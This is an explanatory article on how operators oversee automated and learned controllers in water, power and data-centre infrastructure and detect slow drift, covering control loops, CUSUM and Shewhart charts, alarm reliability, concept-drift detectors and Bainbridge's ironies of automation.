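# Human oversight of automated control in infrastructure, and how operators notice that a system has drifted

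## Who supervises automated controllers, and what drift means

Automated controllers do most of the minute-to-minute work of running power grids, pipelines, railways, water works and data centres. An automated controller is a device or program that measures a process and adjusts it without waiting for a person: it opens a valve on a pipeline, or speeds up the fans that cool a hall of servers. People remain responsible for the result. In a control room, often far from the equipment, an operator watches the automated controllers and can intervene. A supervisor is in charge of a shift of operators, or reviews their work and the system's records. (Many accident reports call the operator a "controller", so the word needs care when reading them.)

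This division of labour works fairly well for sudden failures, such as a burst water main, which changes several readings at once and sets off alarms. Slow changes are harder to notice. Drift is a gradual or lasting departure of a system's behaviour from what its designers or operators expect. It can go unnoticed for months even in a staffed control room, partly because an automated controller that is working properly compensates for it.

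### The control loop and what reaches the control room

In an invented example, a station pumps drinking water into a town's mains and has to keep the pressure at its outlet at 5.0 bar. That pressure is the set point, the value at which someone has set the automated controller to hold a measured quantity. A sensor on the outlet pipe turns the pressure into an electrical signal. The automated controller, a small industrial computer in the station, reads the signal several times a second, compares it with the set point and calculates how fast the pump should turn. A motor drive, the actuator in this loop, changes the pump's speed. The pressure changes, the sensor measures the change, and the loop repeats.

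A common rule for the calculation is:

pump speed = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of all past e), where e = set point − measured pressure

An engineer tunes the constants K₁ and K₂. The K₁ term responds to the current error. The K₂ term keeps raising or lowering the speed as long as any error remains, so the loop can settle only when the measured pressure equals the set point.

None of this needs a control room. The operator monitors the station through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects remote measurements and sends back commands, such as a new set point or an order to stop the pump. SCADA also checks the readings against limits chosen by engineers. If the outlet pressure falls below 4.5 bar, for example, it raises an alarm, a signal that the operator needs to respond. The event log is a time-stamped record of measurements, alarms, commands and faults, most of which nobody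 looks at on the day they are recorded.

If the pump's impeller wears, it moves less water per turn. The pressure starts to sag, and the K₂ term raises the speed until the reading returns to 5.0. Over a year, the speed creeps from 80 to 97 per cent of its maximum, while the pressure display stays steady and no alarm sounds. Then, on a hot evening, demand exceeds what the pump can supply, and the pressure drops within minutes. Bainbridge (1983) described this pattern in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes, so the trend becomes visible only when it is past controlling. She concluded that the automation should also monitor its own variables for unusual movement. In the pumping station, that would mean an alarm on pump speed as well as on pressure, which helps only if somebody thought of it beforehand.

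### Five sources of drift

Equipment wear is a fairly benign source of drift, because the pressure really is 5.0 bar and operators can see evidence of the wear in the logged pump speed.

A sensor that reads wrong is harder to detect. If it reads 0.3 bar too high and the set point is 5.0 bar, the loop still settles where the reading equals the set point, so the true pressure is 5.0 − 0.3 = 4.7 bar. The display, the alarm and the event log all take their number from that one sensor, so they are all wrong in the same way, and an operator can't find the error by comparing them. Finding it takes a second instrument, a technician with a gauge or a run of complaints from customers.

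Sometimes the set point becomes outdated even though every part of the station works. For example, when a developer builds a new estate at the far end of the main, more water flows through the same pipe and loses more pressure to friction. Taps on the top floors then run weak while the outlet stays at 5.0 bar.

A learned controller, one whose behaviour comes from machine learning instead of written rules, adds another source of drift. Say the utility installs one to choose the set point hour by hour. In its training data hot days always brought high demand, so it raises the pressure on hot mornings. Then the utility bans garden watering in dry summers. The temperatures still look like those in the training data, but they no longer predict demand. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) proposes building in relations that physics guarantees, for instance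 that a greater heat load never lowers the power needed for cooling, as a partial defence against false correlations. This would stop a model from learning physically impossible relations, but it would not help with the watering ban, since demand on a hot day can physically be high or low.

The last source of drift is the staff. An alarm for low water in the station's supply tank sounds most nights at about three because the refill starts late. In the first week, the operators ring the duty engineer. By the third month, they silence it without looking, and new recruits learn from their colleagues that the alarm means nothing. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance. It is difficult to detect because the operators' expectations have changed along with the system, so its behaviour can only be compared with what the designers intended.

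In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, an analysis of AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) also count sensor failure and hardware wear among the weaknesses that arise inside a system without an attacker. They warn that reliance on historical data limits how well a model handles new situations. These sources of drift are easy to confuse. A worn pump and a growing town both raise the pump speed, so the operator has to check the flow as well to tell them apart. If speed rises while flow and pressure stay level, the pump is the likely cause.

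### Four ways of reviewing automation

How much of this a person can catch depends on when they look and what is in front of them.

| Way of review | What the reviewer sees | Time to respond | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action beforehand | One proposed action, with any reasons supplied | Until the action is due, usually seconds to minutes | The operator accepts or refuses each new set point |
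| Watching and intervening | Live readings and alarms | From the first visible sign until harm begins | The operator sees the pressure fall and starts a second pump |
| Reviewing logs afterwards | Recorded readings, alarms and commands, as trends if someone plots them | Hours or days, though the harm may already be done | The supervisor goes through last month's pump speeds |
| Periodic audit | Samples of records, settings, calibration and working practice | Weeks, but perhaps only once a year | An engineer checks the sensor against a reference gauge |

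In what Sharma and Pursiainen call "human-in-the-loop" operation, the system acts only after a person approves. In "human-on-the-loop" operation, the system acts on its own and a person may override it. They require approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure, and assign monitoring to steady running. They accept that no person takes part in balancing electrical load within milliseconds, because people are too slow, and safety then depends on limits fixed in the design.

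Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during operation, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. On their account, oversight can discover a failure but can prevent the next one only by triggering some form of control. Logs and audits, for example, do not operate equipment themselves. They are also sceptical of approval, because a person who signs off a computed decision in an otherwise automatic process may supply only a "veneer" of oversight. Auditing logs works only if the audit procedure can identify what went wrong. A further review can help when a reviewer slips, but not when reviewers do not understand the type of failure.

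Approval seems the weakest of the four for catching drift. An operator who must approve every change in pump speed sees a request to go from 88.0 to 88.1 per cent, which is as reasonable as the previous day's request. The drift shows only when someone compares months of records. Even a careful reading of the log misses the faulty pressure sensor, because the log records that sensor's own readings. The audit catches it because the engineer checks the pressure with a separate gauge. The ranking reverses for fast failures, such as a town losing its water supply, because a review the following month would come too late.

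### From first sign to effective action

Oversight of a deviation has four steps. A person or monitoring program has to notice it. Someone has to interpret it, deciding whether it is a fault, a bad reading or nothing. That person has to report it to someone with authority, who then has to act.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a deviation until a person or a monitor detects it. Action delay is the time from the first alarm or report until someone with authority acts effectively on it.

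Suppose the impeller in the pumping station starts to wear on 1 March. On 10 June an operator remarks that the pump is running unusually fast. She spends a week wondering whether demand has grown, and on 17 June tells the maintenance supervisor, who takes the pump out of service on 8 July. The detection delay is 101 days and the action delay is 21 days. The seven days in between count towards neither. If an alarm on pump speed had detected the problem, there would have been no gap, because an alarm ends the detection delay and starts the action delay at the same moment. The time spent working out what the alarm means counts towards the action delay.

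Under that definition, only an effective response ends the interval, so it would have continued if the supervisor had responded on 18 June by raising the alarm limit. The start date is the least certain figure. Nobody saw the wear begin on 1 March, so an investigator would have to infer the date later from the log, and two investigators might well differ by weeks.

### Where learned controllers are in use

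Most automated controllers in infrastructure still follow written rules like the one in the pumping station. The use of learned controllers has gone furthest in data centre cooling and, as far as public accounts show, in one chemical plant. The operators' task there depends on whether the system advises or acts, and on whether it is on trial or in routine use.

In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended data center cooling settings for operators to vet and carry out, according to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the energy savings without the manual work. By August 2018, when MIT Technology Review published *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, the system was setting the cooling itself, and operators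 monitored it instead of approving its recommendations. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, discarded those in which it had low confidence, and sent the best of the rest to the site, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. Operators could leave AI mode at any time and return to ordinary rules.

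Specialists still disagree about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best. MIT Technology Review said it did, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source. Either way, it is a learned controller, since trained networks supply the predictions. The survey does accept a smaller case, live experiments in two commercial buildings with the building-management firm Trane Technologies. The learned program chose set points for the existing automated controllers to follow and handed control back when it could find no safe action. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a similar approach saved energy and water in the company's data centres.

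The newer evidence is stronger but still comes mostly from trials. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) describes a learned controller that directly controlled air-cooling units in a large working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, or about twelve weeks, it saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limit. That is a respectable length for an experiment but a short time for observing drift, because it doesn't cover a full year of weather. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) states that deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres "remains in its early stages".

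*AI cooling optimization* (2026), a note from Uptime Institute, an industry advisory firm, reports growing use of AI for cooling but warns that the advertised savings are not always comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the best-known figure, Google's 40 per cent, has drawn criticism for its lack of peer review.

There is also a stage between advice and control. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test bed for liquid cooling, sets out a path to deployment that includes a "shadow mode". In this mode, the learned controller receives live data and computes its decisions, but the system only logs them for comparison with those of the existing automated controller. Operators can then review the log before the learned controller is able to cause harm.

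The longest record of routine direct control comes from a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, belonging to ENEOS Materials. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional automation had not managed to do. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company and its supplier, Yokogawa, trained a learned controller on a simulator, then for six months had operators check its recommendations and type in the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, the controller ran the valves by itself for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of field testing, and by 2026 it had been in service for more than four years. Rule-based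 limits, the plant's existing alarms and its automatic safety shutdowns stayed in place, and operators could switch the learned controller off.

These results are impressive, but they all come from the seller and a satisfied customer. The Control Global article is sponsored by Yokogawa and reports a talk at Yokogawa's own conference. A manager said there that no model-related problems had occurred in four years, but the article doesn't give the number of operator interventions. The plant staff's account in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* is more informative about supervision than the headline numbers. During the 35 days, operators rang one of the team several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, although they had a switch to turn it off themselves. They were nervous because the system moved the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The staff say the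 operators are now comfortable with it. But operators who are used to surprising behaviour can no longer rely on surprise as a warning, and it is one of the few signs of drift that people can notice without instruments.

Power grids are at an earlier stage. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. It advises operators by giving them several options, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation, so that they neither accept its advice without scrutiny nor ignore it. The paper also describes railway dispatching aids already in use in Switzerland and Germany, while reinforcement learning for rerouting trains is still limited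 to simulators.

American grid companies are mostly preparing to use AI in their operations. Federal funding is supporting AI tools to help grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, has gathered more than 25 organisations to work out how to judge whether an AI application is ready for operational use (T&D World, *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*). PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

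Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) go further in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, writing that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and will leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. For the control room, this reads more like a forecast than a description of current practice. The forecast is plausible, though, because Google and ENEOS both began with advice from AI and moved to direct control once people trusted it.

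### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that when an automated controller does the routine work, the operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Takeovers are rare, and something is usually wrong with the process when they happen, so the operator needs more skill than average. But the automation has been removing the practice that maintains this skill.

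She separated several kinds of loss, the first of which is manual skill. In earlier studies of operators moving a process to a new level, experienced operators made few actions and the process moved smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a few years only watching the process may have become inexperienced again. When the process swings, that operator also cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction.

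Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Operators also need time to build a mental picture of the plant's current state. Those who ran hand-controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from automation at a moment's notice doesn't have that time.

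Bainbridge argued that people also have trouble monitoring automated controllers. Their attention fades when little happens, and making them write a log does not cure this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She called checking the controller's decisions "an impossible task", since companies install these controllers to decide faster and on more variables than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

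The paper is an argument built on other people's studies and on examples from plants and cockpits, with no measurements of how fast skills decay or how often takeovers fail. Bainbridge also limited its scope. She favored automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap, and noted that operators get their practice from alarms where these are frequent. For other processes, she suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator if that idea was "laughable". She worried most about successful plants, which hardly ever need a person to step in and so, she thought, may need the most spending on training.

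Operators of the Yokkaichi column used to adjust two valves by hand every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year across all shifts. Since 2022 the learned controller has made nearly all of these adjustments. If something goes wrong, the plant's plan is for staff to stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for those valves meant adjustment by hand. An operator hired in 2024 may never have done that for a full shift. The consequences are probably modest here, because the separate safety systems remain in force and clumsy control would likely result in wasted steam and off-grade product. An inexperienced operator's mistakes would be more serious in a town's water supply or a transmission grid.

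## How long a small deviation takes to detect in theory

Bainbridge wanted the automation to monitor its own variables for unusual movement. How quickly it can detect such movement depends on how much a variable fluctuates when nothing is wrong, and statisticians can calculate the delay for simple cases.

Suppose a sensor reports the temperature of a pump bearing once an hour. While the bearing is healthy, the readings are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Then the bearing starts to run 1 °C hotter, a shift of half a standard deviation. The most likely reading is now 61 °C, but readings of 61 °C were also common before the change, so one reading is not enough to show that the bearing is running hotter.

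### False alarms against delay

The simplest monitor is the Shewhart chart, a standard tool of factory quality control. It usually raises an alarm when one reading lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, here below 54 °C or above 66 °C. A healthy bearing produces such a reading with probability 0.0027, so false alarms occur about once every 370 readings on average, or every 15 days. After the shift, the probability rises only to 0.0064, so the chart takes about 155 readings on average, or six and a half days, to detect the shift.

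An engineer could tighten the limits to two standard deviations. The chart would then catch the shift in about 14 hours, but a healthy bearing would set off a false alarm every 22 hours. With a few dozen bearings on the screen, false alarms would be so frequent that operators would soon start to ignore them.

The Shewhart chart wastes information because it judges each reading alone. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule, the cumulative sum, that lets small deviations add up:

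S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − mean − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the latest reading. Subtracting the allowance k at each reading pulls the sum back towards zero when there is only ordinary noise, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds the threshold h. Common values are k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations, which for the bearing are 1 °C and 10 °C. A second sum of the same form detects falls.

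An online statistics textbook works an example in *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. It simulates 15 readings and raises their mean by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. At that point the sum stands at 0.14. The next steps, in standard deviations and rounded, are:

| Reading | Deviation from the normal mean | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.50 | 1.59 |
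| 9 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.50 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.50 | 4.34 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.34 + 1.14 − 0.50 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.50 | 5.91 (alarm) |

None of the 15 readings was more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the Shewhart chart gave no alarm. The most extreme reading, at 2.14 standard deviations, came before the change.

The textbook also gives the average number of readings each chart takes to detect a deviation. The figures for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post by the statistics-software company JMP.

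| Shift in standard deviations | Bearing temperature | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 60 °C | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 60.5 °C | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 61 °C | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 62 °C | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 66 °C | 2.0 | 2.6 |

This method detects the bearing's deviation in 38 hours instead of six and a half days, and it gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects big jumps slightly sooner, and engineers often run both.

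### Why halving the shift quadruples the delay

For this problem, no rule does better than Page's by the measure the field still uses. Lorden (1971) introduced that measure in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. He fixed the average time between false alarms and asked which rule has the shortest average delay in the worst case, as described in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He found that Page's rule is best in the limit, as false alarms become ever rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that it is exactly optimal by this measure at any false-alarm rate.

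Both proofs assume that the rule is tuned to the size of the shift that occurs. For normally distributed readings, this means setting k to half the shift, so k = 0.5 is right for a shift of one standard deviation and a compromise for other sizes.

The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, gives the size of the best achievable delay when false alarms are rare:

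delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

In this formula, γ is the average number of readings between false alarms. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence of the change a reading provides on average. If the readings are normally distributed and their mean shifts by δ standard deviations while their spread stays the same, D = δ²/2, so the delay is about 2 ln(γ)/δ². Halving δ makes the delay four times as long.

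The formula is only approximate at realistic false-alarm rates. With γ = 465 and δ = 0.5 it gives 49 readings, while the chart takes 38. It is more accurate for the ratio between delays at different shifts. Halving the shift from one standard deviation to a half, or from a half to a quarter, multiplies the chart's delay by about 3.7. For smaller shifts, a chart with k fixed at 0.5 is close to useless. By JMP's calculation, it takes about 349 readings to respond to a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, hardly sooner than it would have raised a false alarm with no shift.

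Making false alarms rarer adds much less delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. With a rule tuned to the bearing's shift of half a standard deviation, going from a false alarm every 19 days to one a year adds roughly a day to the delay. Engineers who accept frequent false alarms to get faster detection therefore often save too little time to justify them, at least when the shift they care about is not tiny.

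People watching a trend on a screen are worse at detecting small shifts than a cumulative sum chart. Xie and colleagues plot a simulated series whose mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, a change too small to see in the plot. A cumulative sum detected it after 60 readings. Lowering the threshold to detect it sooner caused a false alarm long before the change. The figure of 60 comes from a single run, so it is an illustration and not an average.

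The theory also assumes that a change is permanent. A loose connection that disturbs a reading for only ten minutes violates this assumption. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) cautions that the classical criteria may be inappropriate when an alarm raised after the disturbance has passed is of little use.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

When an alarm sounds, the operator has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 hours, and a monitor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the hours with a fault and 1 per cent of the hours without one. Only about 1 in 100 of its alarms would then occur during a fault.

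In a million hours, 100 have a fault, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the 999,900 healthy hours, which adds 9,999 alarms. Of the 10,098 alarms in total, 99 are correct, or just under 1 per cent. An operator is right to doubt an alarm from this monitor, because faults are much rarer than false alarms.

A second alarm makes a real fault much more likely, provided it is independent of the first. Suppose a different instrument, with the same error rates, checks every hour in which the first one raised an alarm. It confirms 98 of the 99 real faults and wrongly confirms 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. When both alarms sound, the probability of a fault is therefore 98/198, or about 50 per cent. A third independent alarm would raise it to 99 per cent.

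A second alarm from the same sensor is weaker evidence, because a sensor that reads wrong this minute will probably read wrong the next. If 95 per cent of the false alarms repeat, there are about 98 true pairs and 9,499 false ones, so the probability that a pair is true is still 1 per cent. Pipeline operators face this difficulty when a leak alarm keeps returning. The repetition feels like confirmation, but whether it is depends on what would have made the first alarm false. A passing pressure wave should be gone an hour later, so a repeat then is some evidence of a leak, whereas a badly calibrated meter produces the same false alarm all day.

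The 50 per cent is the best case because two instruments can also share a weakness, such as a common power supply or calibration with the same faulty gauge.

### When waiting is cheaper than shutting down

Even a probability of 1 per cent may justify action if the possible loss is large enough. Let p be the probability of a fault, C the cost of a shutdown and L the loss that a shutdown would avoid if the fault is real. Shutting down costs C whether or not there is a fault. Waiting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × L. Waiting is cheaper when

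p × L < C, which is the same as p < C / L

If a shutdown costs £20,000 and would avoid a loss of £1 million, it is worthwhile when p is above 2 per cent. After one alarm from the monitor above, p is 1 per cent, so the operator should carry on. After a second, independent alarm, p is near 50 per cent, so the operator should stop the plant at once. If the loss were £10 million, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent and the first alarm would be enough to justify a shutdown.

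So some action delay is rational, and an operator who carried on after an alarm did not necessarily make a mistake. But the rule is too simple. Operators can usually do something between waiting and shutting down, such as sending a technician with a thermometer, and a check costing £200 would be well worth it at either level of loss. The rule also depends on p, which nobody in a control room knows to within a factor of ten, and it treats the decision as a single event. In practice, an operator who waits has to decide again ten minutes later, when p may have risen and a shutdown may avoid less of the loss because some of the harm is already done.

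### Drift hidden by feedback

All these calculations assume that the reading shifts, but feedback can hold a reading steady for months, as it did with the worn pump. Operators then have to chart a different variable to detect the deviation.

Consider a valve that feeds chilled water to a cooling unit in a data centre. The automated controller holds the air at 24 °C, and when the valve is clean this takes an opening of 50 per cent. Deposits then build up and remove 2 per cent of the valve's original capacity every month. To pass the same flow, the opening after m months has to be 50/(1 − 0.02m) per cent:

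| Months | Air temperature | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 °C | 50% |
| 6 | 24 °C | 57% |
| 12 | 24 °C | 66% |
| 18 | 24 °C | 78% |
| 24 | 24 °C | 96% |
| 25 | 24 °C | 100% |
| 26 | rising | 100% |

The average temperature doesn't shift for 25 months, so D is zero in the formula for the delay, and any alarm from a chart of the average temperature is a false one. Meanwhile, the valve opening changes faster and faster, by 7 percentage points in the first six months and by 18 between months 18 and 24.

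A cumulative sum of the valve opening would reveal the drift much sooner. If the opening normally varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, it has shifted by half a standard deviation after two months. A chart set to give one false alarm a year should catch that in the second or third month, nearly two years before the room warms up. The engineer has to allow for the servers' heat, since the valve also opens further when they are busier.

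Some faults leave the average opening alone as well. A valve that sticks and then jumps makes the temperature swing around its set point, so the mean stays at 24 °C and only the spread grows. Engineers measure this with the Harris index:

Harris index = lowest achievable variance / measured variance

The lowest achievable variance is above zero because every loop has a delay. If the air takes three minutes to respond to the valve, no automated controller can correct a disturbance until at least three minutes after it begins. The variation that disturbances cause in that time sets the minimum, which engineers can estimate from logged readings if they know the delay. An index of 1 means that the loop's variance is at this minimum.

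Suppose the variance floor is 0.04 °C² and the measured variance is 0.05 °C², so the index is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. A year later, the measured variance has doubled to 0.10 °C² and the index has fallen to 0.4. The standard deviation of the temperature has risen from 0.22 to 0.32 °C, and hardly any operator would notice a difference of 0.1 °C on a display that still hovers around 24 °C.

*Performance assessment and tuning of PID control using TLBO* (2021) describes minimum variance as the usual benchmark for PID control, the family of written rules that includes the pump-speed formula at the pumping station. It adds that most PID loops get worse over long operation because of faults in sensors and actuators, poor tuning or changes in their surroundings. Engineers use such indices to audit real control loops. A healthy loop may score well below 1 if somebody tuned it gently to spare the valve, so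 a fall in the index is better evidence of a problem than a low value. A sensor that reads 0.3 °C too high does not change the index, because a constant error adds nothing to the variance.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

A learned controller depends on a relation that its model found in past data, and new data can depart from the model in two ways, both of which matter to operators. Researchers call it "virtual drift" when the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In an exceptional summer at the water utility, for example, temperatures may go beyond anything in the training data while water use still depends on temperature as it did before. The watering ban caused "real drift" because it changed the relation itself.

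The first kind is easier to monitor, because the inputs arrive at once and a program can compare them with the training data. To detect the second, somebody has to know what actually happened. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, describe the loop that most detectors use. For the water utility, with one prediction an hour, it would run like this:

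1. The model predicts the next hour's demand.
2. When the true demand is known, a program scores the prediction as 1 if it was wrong (off by more than a tenth, say) and 0 if it was right.
3. The detector adds the score to its running statistic.
4. If the statistic passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
5. The model may then learn from the new reading, and the loop starts again.

The running statistic can be Page's cumulative sum. Suppose the model is normally wrong in one hour out of ten, so the mean score is 0.1, and suppose k = 0.1 and the threshold h = 4. A wrong prediction adds 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the sum, and a right one subtracts 0.2, down to a minimum of zero. In normal times, one mistake lifts the sum from zero to 0.8, and four right predictions bring it back. After the watering ban, the model is wrong in four hours out of ten. For example, if its predictions are wrong,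 wrong, right and wrong, the sum goes from zero to 0.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 2.2. On average it gains 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2 an hour, so it reaches the threshold after about 20 hours.

The 20-hour figure assumes that the pumping station measures demand every hour. If the true figures came only from customers' meters a month later, detection would take a month and 20 hours. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured this effect in simulated data. His detector found a changed relation after 1,300 samples when outcomes were available immediately, after 2,300 when he delayed them by 1,000 samples, and after 3,300 when he delayed them by 2,000. The delays did not slow the detection of changed inputs. The problem is worst for models that predict slow damage, such as corrosion, because the outcome may take years to appear.

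The fifth step can also prevent detection. A model that keeps learning may adapt to the watering ban within days, and its errors then shrink before their sum reaches the threshold. That's fine if the new behaviour is acceptable. But if a faulty flow meter caused the deviation, the model has learned to treat the faulty readings as normal, much as the cooling valve's automated controller compensated for the deposits.

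An alarm based on the error rate also doesn't tell the operator which kind of drift has occurred. In Oda's tests, these detectors raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted. Retraining the model in response used 2,000 labelled samples and raised its accuracy only from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent. In one test where the relation between inputs and outputs had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60 to 86 per cent. Oda's own detector, which distinguishes the two kinds of drift, made no mistakes in 40 simulated runs. However, these results come from a single-author preprint in which Oda promotes his own method, and he calculates that 40 runs without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to about 9 per cent.

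### How well drift detectors perform

In a broader test, Cerqueira and colleagues took seven real data sets, including electricity prices and gas sensor readings, and inserted a change at a random point, 50 times for each data set and type of change. They ran 14 detectors and counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a set window after the change. To avoid inflated results, they tuned each detector on six of the data sets and tested it on the seventh.

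When the relation between input and outcome changed gradually, SEED, one of the two best detectors overall, caught 59 per cent of the changes (its recall), and 23 per cent of its alarms were correct (its precision). Another detector, GMA, caught nearly every change of every kind, but only 5 to 8 per cent of its alarms were correct. One detector that looks only at inputs was almost perfect when the researchers abruptly reordered the input columns but found nothing when they altered only the outcomes, as expected from the distinction between the two kinds of drift.

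Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found the same with ten detectors on 16 data sets, and no detector was best on every measure. Results also depended heavily on the model being monitored. DDM, a well-known detector, missed 40 per cent of the gradual changes in one data set with one model and 80 per cent with another.

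The two evaluations disagree about individual detectors. Cerqueira and colleagues rank the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative sum, among the worst and say that no tuning changes this. Iovine and colleagues found that it was slow but raised few false alarms, and they rank it as competitive overall. They used default settings and different data, and they also scored detectors differently. For instance, they give no credit for repeated alarms about the same change, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues count each one as correct. Neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a detector for a water works, and a utility would learn more by testing detectors on its own logs with artificial changes inserted.

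Another reason for caution is that in both studies the outcome is known immediately after each prediction. Also, "gradual" in the study by Cerqueira and colleagues means that samples from the old and new conditions alternate for a while, with the new ones becoming more frequent. They left out changes in which the conditions themselves shift continuously, as when a valve fouls or a pump wears.

### What the theory assumes about the readings

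The 38-hour delay for the pump bearing depends on the mean being exactly 60 °C and the standard deviation exactly 2 °C. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, observed that most research sets its false-alarm rate for a given normal distribution in this way. In practice, an engineer has to estimate both numbers from a sample of the log. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports simulations in which a customary sample of 25 small groups of readings gave a standard deviation that was too low half the time, and more than 10 per cent too low a tenth of the time. If the estimate is 10 per cent too low, the limits of a Shewhart chart sit at 2.7 true standard deviations instead of 3, and false alarms come every 144 readings instead of every 370. The textbook's remedy is to widen the limits, which slightly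 increases the delay.

Wider limits do not help if the bearing was already wearing when the engineer took the sample, because the chart's baseline then includes the wear. For equipment that has run for years, there may be no record of how it behaved when new.

The theory also assumes that the change happens all at once. A bearing that warms by a thousandth of a standard deviation every hour takes 500 hours, or about three weeks, to shift by half a standard deviation. Those weeks count towards the detection delay and make up more of it than the chart's 38 hours.

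Independence is probably the assumption that real logs violate most badly. The bearing is warmer on a hot afternoon and when the pump works hard, so a high reading at two o'clock makes a high reading at three more likely. The cumulative sum counts each of these readings as separate evidence of drift. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, and each depends only on the one before, a long sum has three times the variance it would have if the readings were independent. False alarms then become much more frequent, and 38 readings carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Xie and colleagues list such dependence among the main ways modern data depart from the classical assumptions, and give river pollution sensors as one example.

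Faster sampling helps less than the number of readings suggests. A SCADA system that records the bearing's temperature every second can collect 38 readings in less than a minute. But a bearing can't warm and cool in a second, so 3,600 readings in an hour provide little more information than a handful would.

Engineers can remove much of the correlation by predicting the temperature from the weather and the load and charting only the difference between prediction and reading. The chart then depends on the prediction model, which is fitted to past data and can itself drift.

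## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Operators who read cumulative sum charts get tired. Bainbridge based her claim that attention fades where little happens on laboratory experiments that go back to the Second World War. In these experiments, psychologists reduce monitoring to a simple task and insert every signal themselves, so they know exactly when each deviation began and whether it was real. Investigators of a worn pump can only estimate this.

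### The clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen watching airborne radar missed German submarines. He built a blank clock face with a single hand that moved in small, equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection dropped by between 10 and 15 per cent in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

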